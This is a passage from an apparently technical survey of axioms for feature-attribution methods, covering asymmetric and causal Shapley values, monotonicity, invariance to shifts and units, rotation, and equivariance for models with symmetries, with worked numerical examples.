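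| $x_1x_2x_3$ | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| $x_1\max(x_2, x_3)$ | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/3 |

In the second model, the attributions of the two copies add up to the original $1/2$. In the third, the pair gets more credit than the single feature did because the product needs both copies, and in the fourth it gets less because either copy is enough.

Conditional Shapley gives the same attributions for all three models with a copy, because it depends only on outputs that occur in the data. But adding the copy still changes the attributions. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ are independent and each equals 1 with probability 0.5, conditional Shapley gives each of them 0.375 for the model $x_1x_2$. With the copy included, $x_1$ gets 0.417, while $x_2$ and its copy get 0.167 each, or 0.333 together.

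Kumar and colleagues derive the general formulas for this case and apply them to fairness audits. If $x_2$ is a sensitive feature and $x_3$ is a harmless-looking feature perfectly correlated with it, an auditor who includes $x_3$ in the explanation will report a different influence for $x_2$ than one who leaves it out. Neither the data nor the predictions can show which auditor is right.

Symmetry is only part of the cause. It requires copies of a feature to get equal credit, but it doesn't fix their total credit. The total changes because adding a feature changes the orderings over which the Shapley value averages.

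An analyst can avoid the problem by treating the copies as a single feature, but it isn't always obvious which features belong together. Patel and colleagues note, for example, that one text-processing program may split "isn't" into "is" and "n't" before passing it to a model, while another keeps it whole. They want the attributions of the two pieces to add up to the attribution of the whole word, which Shapley values do not guarantee.

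The Banzhaf value does guarantee it. This alternative to the Shapley value averages a feature's marginal contribution over all sets of other features, with equal weight on every set. In the conditional example, $x_2$ has an attribution of $3/8$ without the copy, and $x_2$ and $x_3$ have $3/16$ each with the copy. However, the attribution of $x_1$ still changes, from $3/8$ to $7/16$. The method also violates completeness, because the attributions with the copy sum to $13/16$, while the output exceeds its average by $3/4$.

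### When one feature causes another

Features with equal roles in the value function may have different roles in the world. Frye, Rowat and Feige (2019), in *Asymmetric Shapley values*, point out that two features are symmetric under the conditional value function when they carry the same information about the model's output, whatever else is known. The most common case is a pair of features that determine each other. They argue that if one causes the other, we may want to give all the credit to the cause.

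Their method keeps completeness, linearity and the value-function version of the dummy axiom, and drops symmetry. The ordinary Shapley value gives every ordering equal weight, whereas asymmetric Shapley values let the user choose the weights:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{\pi} w(\pi)\,\bigl(v(\text{features up to and including } i \text{ in } \pi) - v(\text{features before } i \text{ in } \pi)\bigr),$$

where $\pi$ is an ordering and the weights $w(\pi)$ sum to 1. To favour root causes, the user gives equal weight to every ordering in which known causes come before their effects, and no weight to the rest. The user doesn't need a complete causal graph, because features whose relationship is unknown can appear in either order.

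If two binary features are always equal and $x_1$ causes $x_2$, the only permitted order is $x_1$ then $x_2$. At $(1, 1)$, learning $x_1$ raises the expected output from $1/2$ to 1 and learning $x_2$ adds nothing, so the attributions are $(1/2, 0)$ instead of $(1/4, 1/4)$. This holds even for the model $f = x_2$, which doesn't use $x_1$.

A longer chain shows how much the attributions depend on the order. In an example from *MinShap* (2026), $x_1$ causes $x_2$, $x_2$ causes $x_3$, and $x_3$ causes the outcome. The first feature has variance 1, and each later step adds independent noise with variance 1. The table divides the outcome's predictable variance, which is 3, among the features.

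| Orderings used | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| All six (Shapley value) | 1/3 | 5/6 | 11/6 |
| Causes before effects | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Effects before causes | 0 | 0 | 3 |

If causes come first in the ordering, each feature is credited with the variation that originates in it. If effects come first, all the credit goes to $x_3$, the only feature a good model needs. The Shapley value averages over all orderings, so $x_1$ and $x_2$ get credit even though they add nothing once $x_3$ is known.

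Frye and colleagues tried the first of these orders on census data, with a neural network that predicted whether a person earns more than \$50,000. They placed age, sex, native country and race before the other features, such as education and marital status. Sex had a fairly small average Shapley value but the largest asymmetric one, because it helps predict marital status, occupation and working hours, which help predict income.

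Frye and colleagues used the opposite order to test for discrimination in simulated university admissions. In the first dataset, the university admitted 62% of men and 38% of women, but only because more women applied to the more competitive department. In the second, men also benefited from referrals that the data did not record. They placed the choice of department before gender, so that the attribution to gender measured only what gender added once the department was known. This attribution was close to zero in the first dataset and clearly above zero in the second. Ordinary Shapley values for gender would generally be non-zero in both.

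The same freedom makes the results easy to misread. Frye and colleagues also explained a network that detects epileptic seizures from one-second recordings of brain activity, adding the 178 time steps in chronological order. The attributions fell by a factor of about 100 after the first 25 steps. Each recording was an arbitrary snapshot, so its start was no more informative than its end. The early steps received most of the attribution because they were added first, and adding the steps in reverse would presumably have favoured the late ones.

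### Objections to asymmetric values

*Theoretical Evaluation of Asymmetric Shapley Values for Root-Cause Analysis* (Kelen, Petreczky and colleagues, 2023) shows that putting a cause first can reduce the credit it gets. The first feature gets the credit for information that both features carry, but the second gets the credit for information that only their combination provides. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ are independent with mean zero and the target is $x_1x_2$, learning $x_1$ alone doesn't change the expected target, so all the credit goes to $x_2$. For the target $(2x_1 + 2x_2)^2$ with standard normal features, $x_1$ explains a variance of 32 and $x_2$ the remaining 96, although they play identical roles in the formula.

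An engineer looking for the root cause of a fault could therefore blame a later symptom. Kelen and colleagues recommend using asymmetric values with additive models, which have no such interactions between features. This makes the method more dependable but restricts the choice of model.

*Causal Shapley Values* makes a related objection about stability. Suppose a network outputs 1 if exactly one of two independent binary features is 1, and 0 otherwise, and each feature is 1 half of the time. When the output is 1, each feature has a Shapley value of $1/4$. If an analyst then declares that $x_1$ comes before $x_2$ causally, but with an effect of zero strength, the asymmetric values change to 0 for $x_1$ and $1/2$ for $x_2$, even though the data and the model are the same.

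The paper's alternative keeps symmetry and puts the causal knowledge into the value function, which is the expected output after setting the known features by intervention. Intervening on a feature changes its effects but not its causes. The method then averages over all feature orderings as usual. The paper's main example is a model that predicts bicycle rentals from temperature and ignores the season, although the season affects the temperature.

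For example, suppose the model predicts 100 more rentals for every extra degree and the average temperature over the year is 15 degrees. On two 13-degree days, one in October and one in December, the model predicts 200 fewer rentals than average. Suppose also that the normal temperature is 17 degrees in October and 7 in December.

| Method | October: season, temperature | December: season, temperature |
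|---|---|---|
| Marginal Shapley | 0, −200 | 0, −200 |
| Causal Shapley | 100, −300 | −400, 200 |
| Asymmetric Shapley | 200, −400 | −800, 600 |

Marginal Shapley gives both days the same explanation. The other two methods show that 13 degrees is cold for October and warm for December, but asymmetric Shapley gives the season twice as much credit as causal Shapley does.

In this example, ordinary conditional Shapley agrees with causal Shapley. They differ when two features are correlated only because of a common cause, as obesity and sleep apnoea might be because of a person's genes. If the model ignores one of these features, conditional Shapley still gives it credit, but causal Shapley doesn't, because intervening on it wouldn't change the other feature. An asymmetric method that uses the conditional value function also wrongly credits the ignored feature, because neither feature comes before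 the other in the causal order.

*Causal Shapley Values* concedes that asymmetric values may be better when events have a clear order in time, since there is evidence that people tend to blame the first cause in a sequence. It adds that users can combine asymmetric weights with the causal value function. An analyst can therefore use causal knowledge with or without the symmetry axiom.

Kumar and colleagues regard the method's sensitivity to prior causal knowledge as a significant limitation, but they credit it with solving the problem of redundant copies. They claim that if the copy $x_3$ is a known effect of $x_2$, it gets zero and the other attributions return to what they were without it. The copy does get zero, but whether the other attributions return to their earlier values depends on how the orderings are weighted. Three orderings place $x_2$ before $x_3$, and $x_1$ comes before $x_2$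 in only one of them. With equal weights, the conditional example gives $(0.417, 0.333, 0)$ rather than $(0.375, 0.375, 0)$.

Frye and colleagues accept that wrong causal assumptions would cancel the method's benefits, and they advise users to have an expert check the assumptions. Software has made both approaches easier to use. *shapr* (2025) describes a package for R and Python that computes asymmetric and causal Shapley values, but the user must still supply at least a partial causal order. For causal values, the user must also specify which groups of features have a hidden common cause.

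### Monotonicity within one model and between two

If a model's output rises with a feature, people expect the attributions to reflect this. Demand monotonicity makes the expectation precise by comparing two explicands under one model. Suppose $f$ never decreases as $x_i$ increases, and the explicands $x$ and $y$ differ only in feature $i$, with $y_i > x_i$. Then

$$\phi_i(f, y, x') \geq \phi_i(f, x, x').$$

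The name comes from cost sharing, where a feature's value corresponds to the amount a participant demands. If a rule violates the axiom, a participant can sometimes lower their bill by demanding more.

Baseline Shapley satisfies demand monotonicity. It attributes to a feature the average of its marginal contributions, each of which is the change in output when $x_i$ replaces its baseline value. If the output never falls as $x_i$ rises, these contributions and their average can't fall either. Marginal Shapley also satisfies demand monotonicity because it is an average of Baseline Shapley values.

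Conditional Shapley can lower a feature's attribution even when increasing the feature raises the output. Sundararajan and Najmi use the model $100x_1 + x_2$ with three equally common records, $(1, 1)$, $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$. Going from $(1, 0)$ to $(1, 1)$ raises the output from 100 to 101, but the attribution of $x_2$ falls from 16.1 to −7.9. The value $x_2 = 0$ gets a positive attribution because it implies that $x_1 = 1$, and $x_2 = 1$ gets a negative one because it makes $x_1 = 1$ less likely. Someone comparing the two explanations would conclude that raising $x_2$ lowers the output.

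Strong monotonicity compares two models at the same explicand. It comes from a 1985 paper by the game theorist Peyton Young, and Lundberg and Lee adopted it under the name consistency. In terms of marginal contributions, it requires of any two models $f$ and $g$ that

$$v_g(S \cup \{i\}) - v_g(S) \;\geq\; v_f(S \cup \{i\}) - v_f(S) \ \text{ for all } S \;\Rightarrow\; \phi_i(g) \geq \phi_i(f).$$

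A developer who retrains a model so that income matters more in every combination of other features would expect income's attribution not to fall. The axiom also implies that a feature with the same marginal contributions in two models must have the same attribution in both. This rules out dividing the total equally among the features a model uses. At $(1, 1)$ with baseline zero, an equal split gives $x_1$ an attribution of 50.5 for $100x_1 + x_2$ and 51 for $100x_1 + 2x_2$, although $x_1$ contributes 100 in both.

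Strong monotonicity can therefore serve some of the same purposes as linearity without requiring anyone to add models together. Patel and colleagues cite an earlier argument that it suits model explanations better than linearity, and some uniqueness theorems use it instead.

Whether a method satisfies the axiom depends on how we measure a feature's effect. Sundararajan and Najmi use gradients. In their version, if neither $f$ nor $g$ ever falls as feature $i$ increases, and $g$ rises at least as steeply as $f$ at every point, then the feature's attribution for $g$ must be at least as large in magnitude as its attribution for $f$. Integrated Gradients satisfies this version because it adds up gradients along the same path for both models.

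Integrated Gradients doesn't satisfy Lundberg and Lee's version of consistency with the baseline value function. At $(1, 1)$ with baseline zero, the models $x_1x_2$ and $x_1^2x_2$ have the same output for every combination of present and absent features, so consistency requires the same attributions. Integrated Gradients gives $x_1$ an attribution of $1/2$ for the first model and $2/3$ for the second, because it also depends on how the models behave between the baseline and the explicand.

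Marginal Shapley has the reverse pattern. It satisfies consistency for its own value function but can fail the gradient version, even with independent features, because making a model steeper changes both the prediction and the average it is compared with. In another of Sundararajan and Najmi's examples, $x_1$ is equally likely to be 1, 2 or 3, and the models are $\sqrt{x_1} + x_2$ and $x_1 + x_2$. The second is steeper in $x_1$ over this range. At $x_1 = 2$, the attribution of $x_1$ is 0.032 for the first model but zero for the second, because $\sqrt{2}$ is slightly above the average of $\sqrt{x_1}$ while 2 is exactly the average of $x_1$.

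### When a rising feature loses credit

Integrated Gradients fails demand monotonicity even for simple models. Suppose a clerk types $x_1$ pages an hour, checks $x_2$ pages an hour, and has to do both for every page. Each page takes $1/x_1 + 1/x_2$ hours, so the number of finished pages per hour is

$$f(x_1, x_2) = \frac{x_1x_2}{x_1 + x_2}.$$

We use a baseline of zero and set $f = 0$ there. The derivative with respect to $x_1$ is $x_2^2/(x_1 + x_2)^2$, which is constant along the straight path from the baseline to the explicand, so Integrated Gradients attributes $x_1$ times this derivative to the first feature. Baseline Shapley gives each feature half of the output, because the output is zero when only one feature is nonzero.

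| Explicand | Output | Integrated Gradients | Baseline Shapley |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(1, 1)$ | 0.5 | $(0.25,\ 0.25)$ | $(0.25,\ 0.25)$ |
| $(3, 1)$ | 0.75 | $(0.1875,\ 0.5625)$ | $(0.375,\ 0.375)$ |

At $(1, 1)$, symmetry and completeness require the two features to split the credit equally. When the clerk learns to type three times as fast, the output rises by 50%, but under Integrated Gradients the credit for typing falls by 25%. Checking speed hasn't changed, yet its attribution rises by 0.3125, more than the increase in output.

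One defence is that the method reflects diminishing returns. At $(1, 1)$ the output rises at a rate of 0.25 per unit of typing speed, and at $(3, 1)$ at a rate of only 0.0625. Integrated Gradients applies the lower rate to all three units of typing speed, including the first, so the attribution is $3 \times 0.0625 = 0.1875$. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* states its own monotonicity axiom for attributions per unit of input, and on that scale the fall from 0.25 to 0.0625 fairly describes how much an extra unit adds.

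Typing's total attribution falls because Integrated Gradients transfers credit from typing to checking. Diminishing returns alone can't explain the fall. The function $\sqrt{x_1}$ also has diminishing returns, but $x_1$ is its only feature, so completeness makes the attribution rise with $x_1$.

That transfer is reasonable if the question is what limits the output. As typing gets faster, the clerk's output approaches one finished page an hour, the speed of checking alone. Integrated Gradients then gives almost all the credit to checking, while Baseline Shapley still gives half to typing. A manager deciding which skill to train would learn more from Integrated Gradients, although the gradient at the explicand would be a more direct guide.

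This fall in attribution is a defect if people compare explanations over time. Suppose a credit score had this form, with income as $x_1$. An applicant whose income tripled would see their score rise but the attribution to income fall, and might conclude that the extra income had counted against them. Baseline Shapley avoids this for every model whose output never decreases as income rises.

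## If the input is transformed without changing the prediction, what should the explanation do?

It depends on the transformation. A change of units, like the earlier one from Celsius to Fahrenheit, should presumably leave the attributions unchanged. Shifting a photograph to the right moves the evidence, so the attributions should shift with it. An explanation that stays the same under a transformation is invariant, and one that changes in the same way as the input is equivariant.

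### Changes of origin and units

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods*, studied one of the simplest transformations, which adds a constant to the input. They trained a network to recognise handwritten digits, with pixel values from 0 for black to 1 for white. They then subtracted 1 from every value, so that black became −1 and white became 0, and built a second network for these inputs without retraining. A neuron in the first layer computes $w^\top x + b$, where $w$ contains its weights and $b$ is a constant. If $m$ is the shift, changing the constant to $b - w^\top m$ cancels it exactly:

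$$w^\top(x + m) + b - w^\top m = w^\top x + b.$$

The two networks have the same weights and gradients and give the same output for every image. Kindermans and colleagues therefore required an attribution method to give the same result for both, a property they called input invariance.

The gradient by itself passed the test. Gradient times input failed, because it multiplies the gradient by the shifted pixel values. Layer-wise relevance propagation, which sends the output back through the network's layers, failed for the same reason. Integrated Gradients passed with a black image as its baseline and failed with a baseline of zero. SmoothGrad, which averages another method's results over noisy copies of the input, passed or failed along with that method.

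For example, the one-feature model $2x$ outputs 6 at $x = 3$. If we add 10 to the feature, the matching model is $2x - 20$, which outputs the same value at $x = 13$. With a baseline of zero, Integrated Gradients gives 6 for the first model and 26 for the second, because the second model outputs −20 at zero. Moving the baseline to 10 along with the input restores the attribution of 6. The table also includes a change of units that multiplies the feature by 10.

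| Method | $2x$ at 3 | $2x - 20$ at 13 | $0.2x$ at 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 2 | 2 | 0.2 |
| Gradient times input | 6 | 26 | 6 |
| Integrated Gradients, baseline fixed at 0 | 6 | 26 | 6 |
| Integrated Gradients, baseline converted with the input | 6 | 6 | 6 |

The gradient stays the same when the input's origin shifts, but it changes with the input's units because it measures the change in output per unit of input. Multiplying the gradient by the input removes the dependence on units but makes the attribution depend on the origin.

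The axiom about units that Sundararajan and Najmi list, affine scale invariance, covers both changes. Let $T$ replace feature $i$ with $cx_i + d$, where $c$ is not zero, and let $g$ be the model adjusted to the new scale, so that $g(Tx) = f(x)$. The axiom requires

$$\phi(g, Tx, Tx') = \phi(f, x, x').$$

(This formula corrects the one in their paper, which applies the conversion to the model in the wrong direction.) Integrated Gradients satisfies the axiom because the conversion multiplies the distance from the baseline by $c$ and divides the slope by $c$.

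Affine scale invariance converts the baseline along with the explicand, whereas Kindermans and colleagues' zero-baseline test uses zero in both encodings. Zero represents a black image for the first network and a white one for the second. The attributions differ because one compares the digit with a black image and the other compares it with a white one.

Baseline Shapley satisfies the stronger condition that attributions stay the same under any reversible recoding of a single feature, such as taking the logarithm of income. This is because it only uses the model's outputs at combinations of explicand and baseline values. Integrated Gradients attributions can change under such recodings. In the earlier example of $x_1^2x_2$ at $(1, 1)$, they were $(2/3, 1/3)$. If a developer supplies $z = x_1^2$ as the first feature instead, the model becomes $zx_2$ and the attributions become $(1/2, 1/2)$.

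### Are these failures of the method?

Kindermans and colleagues also showed that a fixed rule for the baseline can fail badly. They added a faint checkerboard to every image and adjusted the network to cancel it. The checkerboard then appeared in the attributions from Integrated Gradients even with the black baseline, because they had defined that baseline as a uniform image of the lowest pixel value in the data. For the transformed images, the correct baseline is the original black image plus the checkerboard.

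They then worked backwards from a chosen attribution $s$. For gradient times input, the shift that produces it, computed pixel by pixel, is

$$m = \frac{s}{\nabla f(x)} - x.$$

In the one-feature example, a shift of $100/2 - 3 = 47$ produces an attribution of 100 at $x = 3$. The input becomes 50, the matching model is $2x - 94$, and the output is still 6. Kindermans and colleagues chose a drawing of a cat as the attribution for a digit, and limited the shift to 0.3 per pixel so that the digit remained visible. The cat appeared in the attributions from gradient times input, Integrated Gradients with either baseline, and layer-wise relevance propagation. Only PatternAttribution was unaffected, because it takes its reference point from the covariance of the data, much like the patterns for linear models in an earlier section, and adding a constant does not change a covariance.

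Someone who knows about the shift can avoid all the failures of Integrated Gradients by shifting the baseline too. Sarpong and Commey argue that dependence on the baseline counts as a failure only if researchers don't state their baseline, or if they present the result as the one correct attribution. They cite a case in which switching between zero and average baselines reversed the sign of most features' attributions for the same model and input.

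That defence doesn't help someone who receives an explanation without knowing how the developers prepared the data. People would notice a cat in the explanation of a digit, but as Kindermans and colleagues point out, they might not notice a similar distortion in an explanation of audio or text. Normalising the data removes a constant shift before it reaches the model, but doesn't protect against other transformations.

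Some changes of encoding also lose information. In *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025) kept a classifier of US census records fixed and replaced each person's age with the median of one of 12 age ranges. For one person, age fell from first to fifth in importance, although the predicted class stayed the same. Putting White people in the same category as either Black or Asian people could reduce the importance of race to almost zero. A lender could use such changes to hide discrimination.

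Affine scale invariance doesn't apply when ages are grouped into ranges, because nobody can recover an exact age from a range. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) points out that grouping values also changes the input that the classifier receives. For a linear model, for example, marginal Shapley would give age an attribution of zero for everyone whose range has a median equal to the average age, however far their real age is from that average. The paper also notes that KernelSHAP and LIME use random sampling, so their attributions vary between runs on the same input. A change of encoding has a real effect only if it changes the attributions by more than this variation.

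### Rotating a whole dataset

Changing the origin or units affects each feature separately, but a rotation mixes features. In *Axiomatic Characterization of Data-Driven Influence Measures for Classification*, Sliwinski, Strobel and Zick (2017) propose six axioms, one of which requires attributions to rotate with the data. Like Datta and colleagues, they assume access only to labelled records, not to the classifier. Each record is labelled 1 or −1, and a positive attribution to a feature means that raising the feature's value should make the explicand's label more likely.

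1. Adding the same vector to every record leaves the attributions unchanged.
2. Rotating or reflecting every record rotates or reflects the attribution vector in the same way.
3. The attributions change continuously as the records move.
4. Swapping all the labels leaves the attributions unchanged.
5. Adding a record with a higher value of feature $i$ than the explicand cannot lower the attribution to $i$ if the new record has the explicand's label, and cannot raise it if the label is different.
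6. If all the labels except the explicand's are random, every attribution is zero on average.

The fifth axiom is monotonicity and the sixth is non-bias. Under monotonicity, if a bank refuses an old applicant, finding that it also refused an even older one should strengthen the case that age was the reason.

Sliwinski and colleagues prove that a measure satisfies all six axioms if and only if it has the form

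$$\phi(x) = \sum_{y \neq x} s(y)\,\alpha(\|y - x\|)\,(y - x),$$

where $s(y)$ is 1 if $y$ has the same label as $x$ and −1 otherwise, and $\alpha$ is any function of distance that is never negative. They call these monotone influence measures. Each record with the explicand's label pulls the attribution vector towards itself, and each record with the other label pushes it away.

The proof builds the dataset one record at a time.

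1. With a single record, we can shift it to the origin, where no rotation moves it. Its attribution vector must therefore also be unaffected by every rotation, and only the zero vector is.
2. Adding a record $y$ can change the attributions only along the line between $x$ and $y$. If the change pointed in any other direction, we could rotate the data so that $y$ had a higher first feature than $x$ but the change in the first attribution had the wrong sign, which would violate monotonicity.
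3. For two records, shifts and rotations can move any pair onto any other pair the same distance apart, so the size of the change depends only on distance. Non-bias makes the pull from a matching label as strong as the push from a different one.
4. Suppose the formula holds for smaller datasets and we add two records, $y$ and $z$. If $y$ comes last, the result lies on a line parallel to $y - x$. If $z$ comes last, it lies on a line parallel to $z - x$. These lines cross at one point, which is the one given by the formula. Continuity covers the case where the lines are parallel.

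The axioms don't determine $\alpha$, and the choice can change which feature has the larger influence. Suppose the explicand is $(0, 0)$ with label 1, and the data also contain $(3, 4)$ with label 1 and $(0, 2)$ with label −1. With $\alpha(d) = 1/d$, the attributions are $(0.6, 0.8) - (0, 1) = (0.6, -0.2)$, so the first feature has the larger influence. With $\alpha(d) = 1/d^2$, they are $(0.12, 0.16) - (0, 0.5) = (0.12, -0.34)$, so the second feature does.

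Sliwinski and colleagues used $1/d^2$ on 12,156 small photographs of happy and sad faces. For one happy face, the method credited a bright mouth with dark corners, and changing the image in the direction of the attributions seemed to widen the smile. For a tilted face, neither this method nor the two they compared it with gave a meaningful explanation, probably because most faces in the data were upright. Datta and colleagues' measure would have been zero for every pixel, because no two photographs differ in only one pixel.

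Non-bias, the axiom about random labels, can lead to nonzero attributions for features that make no difference to the label. Suppose the data contain only $(0, 0)$ and $(3, 4)$, both with label 1. With $\alpha(d) = 1/d$, the attributions at $(0, 0)$ are $(0.6, 0.8)$. This happens because the average attribution over random labels must be zero, so if a different label has an effect, a matching label must have one too. Sliwinski and colleagues criticise an older method, based on the slope of an estimated probability, for violating the axiom, but that method gives zero when all the labels are the same, which is arguably the better answer.

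A requirement about rotation is also strange when features have different units, since rotating the axes of a dataset with age and income would mix years and dollars. The six axioms are also incompatible with invariance to units. If we rescale the first feature so that $(3, 4)$ becomes $(6, 4)$, its distance from the explicand rises from 5 to about 7.2. Keeping both attributions the same would require $6\alpha(7.2) = 3\alpha(5)$ and $4\alpha(7.2) = 4\alpha(5)$, which is possible only if $\alpha$ is zero at both distances. The same argument works at every distance, so only the method that gives zero to everything satisfies both the six axioms and invariance to units. The axioms suit pixels better, since pixels all have the same unit.

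### Completeness conflicts with rotation

Completeness fixes the sum of the attributions, but rotating a vector changes the sum of its entries. Take the model $x_1x_2$ at $(1, 1)$ with baseline zero. Baseline Shapley and Integrated Gradients both give $(1/2, 1/2)$. Now turn the axes by 45 degrees, so that the new features are

$$u = \frac{x_1 + x_2}{\sqrt2}, \qquad v = \frac{x_2 - x_1}{\sqrt2}.$$

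The model becomes $(u^2 - v^2)/2$ and the explicand becomes $(1.41, 0)$. This model is additive and $v$ is at its baseline, so both methods give attributions of $(1, 0)$. Rotating the original attributions would give $(0.71, 0)$, which does not add up to the output of 1.

A complete method, whose attributions sum to the difference in output between explicand and baseline, cannot satisfy the rotation axiom unless that difference is zero. Rotating the axes by 180 degrees reverses the sign of both features, so the axiom requires both attributions, and therefore their sum, to change sign. The rotation doesn't change the difference in output, so completeness requires the sum to stay the same.

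Affine scale invariance requires the attributions to stay the same under this half turn, because reversing a feature's sign is a change of units with $c = -1$. The two axioms suit different kinds of attribution. A complete attribution is a share of the output, which shouldn't become negative because someone records debts as positive numbers instead of negative ones. Sliwinski and colleagues' attribution is a direction in which to move the explicand, so it has to turn with the axes. The gradient is also a direction. At $(1, 1)$ the gradient of $x_1x_2$ is $(1, 1)$, and in the turned axes it is $(1.41, 0)$, as the rotation axiom requires.

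For most tabular data, giving up rotation matters little, because nobody wants to explain a loan decision with a mixture of income and age. It matters more when the axes are arbitrary, as with the three channels of a motion sensor that could have been mounted at any angle. An analyst can then treat the three channels as a single feature. Neither the sum of their Integrated Gradients attributions nor the Baseline Shapley value of the combined feature depends on the angle.

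### Models with a symmetry

So far, each transformation has come with a matching change to the model, but many models give the same output for a transformed input without being changed. The output of a network that detects abnormal heartbeats may not depend on when a recording starts, and the output of a network for molecules usually doesn't depend on the order in which a file lists the atoms. Let $G$ be a group of such transformations, which means that applying two in a row gives a transformation in $G$ and that each can be undone by one in $G$. If each transformation is a matrix $P$, the model is invariant when $f(Px) = f(x)$ for every input $x$ and every $P$ in $G$.

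Crabbé and van der Schaar (2023), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Interpretability Methods through Explanation Invariance and Equivariance*, argue that a faithful explanation of such a model must respect the same symmetry, but that different explanations should do so in different ways. An attribution says where the evidence is, so it should move with the input:

$$\phi(Px) = P\,\phi(x).$$

People usually display attributions for an image as a picture called a saliency map. If the image shifts, the map should shift with it. Other methods report which training examples influenced the prediction, or whether a concept such as stripes is present. Those answers should stay the same, because shifting the image doesn't add stripes or change which training examples resemble it.

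Exact equality is too much to expect in practice, so Crabbé and van der Schaar measure how close a method comes. Their equivariance score is the average similarity between the explanation of the transformed input and the transformed explanation of the original:

$$\mathrm{Equiv}(\phi, x) = \frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{P \in G} \cos\bigl(\phi(Px),\, P\phi(x)\bigr).$$

The cosine is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The invariance score compares $\phi(Px)$ with $\phi(x)$ instead, and for yes-or-no concepts it uses the share of answers that agree.

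For example, suppose a signal has four time steps arranged in a circle, and the model adds up the products of neighbouring values:

$$f(x) = x_1x_2 + x_2x_3 + x_3x_4 + x_4x_1.$$

Shifting the signal around the circle doesn't change the output, which is 2 for both $(1, 2, 0, 0)$ and $(0, 1, 2, 0)$. With a baseline of zero, Integrated Gradients gives $(1, 1, 0, 0)$ for the first signal and $(0, 1, 1, 0)$ for the second, so its attributions shift with the signal. With the baseline $(1, 0, 0, 0)$, it gives $(0, 2, 0, 0)$ and $(-0.5, 1.5, 1, 0)$. The second attribution should have been $(0, 0, 2, 0)$, and its cosine similarity to that vector is 0.53. The equivariance score, which averages this similarity over all four shifts, is 0.67.

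### What guarantees equivariance

The example fails because the baseline is not symmetric. Crabbé and van der Schaar prove that Integrated Gradients is equivariant for an invariant model if every transformation in the group leaves the baseline unchanged and only rearranges the features.

The proof starts with the gradient. Differentiating both sides of $f(Px) = f(x)$ gives $P^\top \nabla f(Px) = \nabla f(x)$. If $P$ is a rotation, a reflection or a rearrangement of the features, then $P^\top$ undoes $P$, so

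$$\nabla f(Px) = P\,\nabla f(x).$$

The gradient alone is therefore equivariant without the other conditions. Integrated Gradients also needs the path to transform correctly. If $Px' = x'$, then

$$x' + \alpha(Px - x') = P\bigl(x' + \alpha(x - x')\bigr),$$

so the path to the transformed explicand is the transformed path, and $P$ transforms every gradient along it.

The last step multiplies the average gradient by $x - x'$, one feature at a time. If $P$ only rearranges features, we can multiply before or after rearranging and get the same result. A rotation can make the order matter. Rotating $(1, 1)$ by 45 degrees gives $(1.41, 0)$, and multiplying that vector by itself entry by entry gives $(2, 0)$. Multiplying first gives $(1, 1)$, which rotates to $(1.41, 0)$.

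The second condition also avoids the conflict with completeness, because rearranging a vector's entries doesn't change their sum. Where the condition fails, equivariance may be the wrong requirement. For example, the model $x^2$ is invariant under a change of sign, and Integrated Gradients with baseline zero gives 9 at both 3 and −3. A low equivariance score would not be a defect here, because equivariance would require −9 at −3, which would wrongly indicate that the feature had lowered the output.

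The same two conditions guarantee equivariance for methods that replace one feature at a time with its baseline value and record the change in output. For shifts, any image of one uniform colour, such as a black image, satisfies the condition on the baseline, but a photograph drawn at random from the training data does not.

### Averaging over the transformations

Crabbé and van der Schaar also show how to repair an explanation that should be invariant but isn't. They explain every transformed version of the input and average the results. The average is the same whichever version we start with, because transforming the input only changes the order of the versions. In an experiment with concept explanations of heartbeat recordings and images of clothing, the invariance score rose steadily as they included more transformations and reached 1 with all of them.

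This repair would ruin an attribution. In the circular example with baseline zero, averaging the four shifted attributions gives $(0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5)$, which no longer shows where the signal is. To get an equivariant result, we have to undo each transformation before averaging:

$$\phi_{\text{eq}}(x) = \frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{P \in G} P^{-1}\phi(Px).$$

With the asymmetric baseline $(1, 0, 0, 0)$, this gives $(1, 1.375, -0.25, -0.125)$. The attributions still sum to 2, and most of the credit is in the right place. For Integrated Gradients, the result is the same as averaging over all four shifted versions of the baseline, so it satisfies the condition that the reference point be symmetric.

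### Experiments on networks with symmetries

Crabbé and van der Schaar measured their scores on heartbeat recordings, molecules, three-dimensional point clouds, film reviews and images. As symmetries, they used wraparound shifts for the recordings and some of the images, and reorderings for the atoms, points and words. There were far too many reorderings to test them all, so for molecules and point clouds they sampled 50 for each input.

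Two attribution methods consistently failed even when the model was exactly invariant. Both use random baselines. Gradient SHAP averages gradients between randomly chosen baselines and the input being explained, and feature permutation replaces a feature's value with one from another record. In one example, a network gave a picture of a T-shirt exactly the same probability before and after a shift, but Gradient SHAP produced clearly different maps. Averaging over enough baselines from a symmetric distribution would remove the problem, so part of the failure comes from using too few samples.

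Methods that identify influential training examples from the model's loss were always invariant, because the input affects the loss only through the model's output. Methods that compare internal layers, including the concept explanations, were invariant only when they used an invariant layer.

The more worrying results came from networks that were only nearly invariant. Two image classifiers were designed to favour, but not enforce, the same output for rotated and reflected images. Their predictions remained almost invariant throughout training, but their gradients lost their equivariance. Crabbé and van der Schaar found the same pattern in networks they had trained to ignore shifts by using shifted copies of the data. They warn that a method's score on an exactly invariant model is a poor guide to its score on a nearly invariant one.

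A small ripple in the function is enough to break the explanation's equivariance. The model $x_1 + x_2 + 0.01\sin(100x_1)$ changes by at most 0.02 when we swap its two features, but its gradient is $(1 + \cos(100x_1),\, 1)$, whose first entry ranges from 0 to 2. Integrated Gradients with baseline zero would handle this example well, since the ripple adds at most 0.01 to the attribution. In the experiments, though, methods other than the plain gradient also lost equivariance.

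### When the model's evidence really changes

A low equivariance score on a nearly invariant network doesn't prove that the explanation is wrong. The axiom assumes that the model gives the same output for every input and its transformed version. If only one prediction stays the same, the correct attributions may not transform as the input does. For example, the model $x_1^2 + 3x_2$ outputs 7 at both $(1, 2)$ and $(2, 1)$. With baseline zero, linearity, completeness and the dummy axiom require attributions of $(1, 6)$ at the first point and $(4, 3)$ at the second. Equivariance would instead require $(6, 1)$ at the second point, which is wrong for this model.

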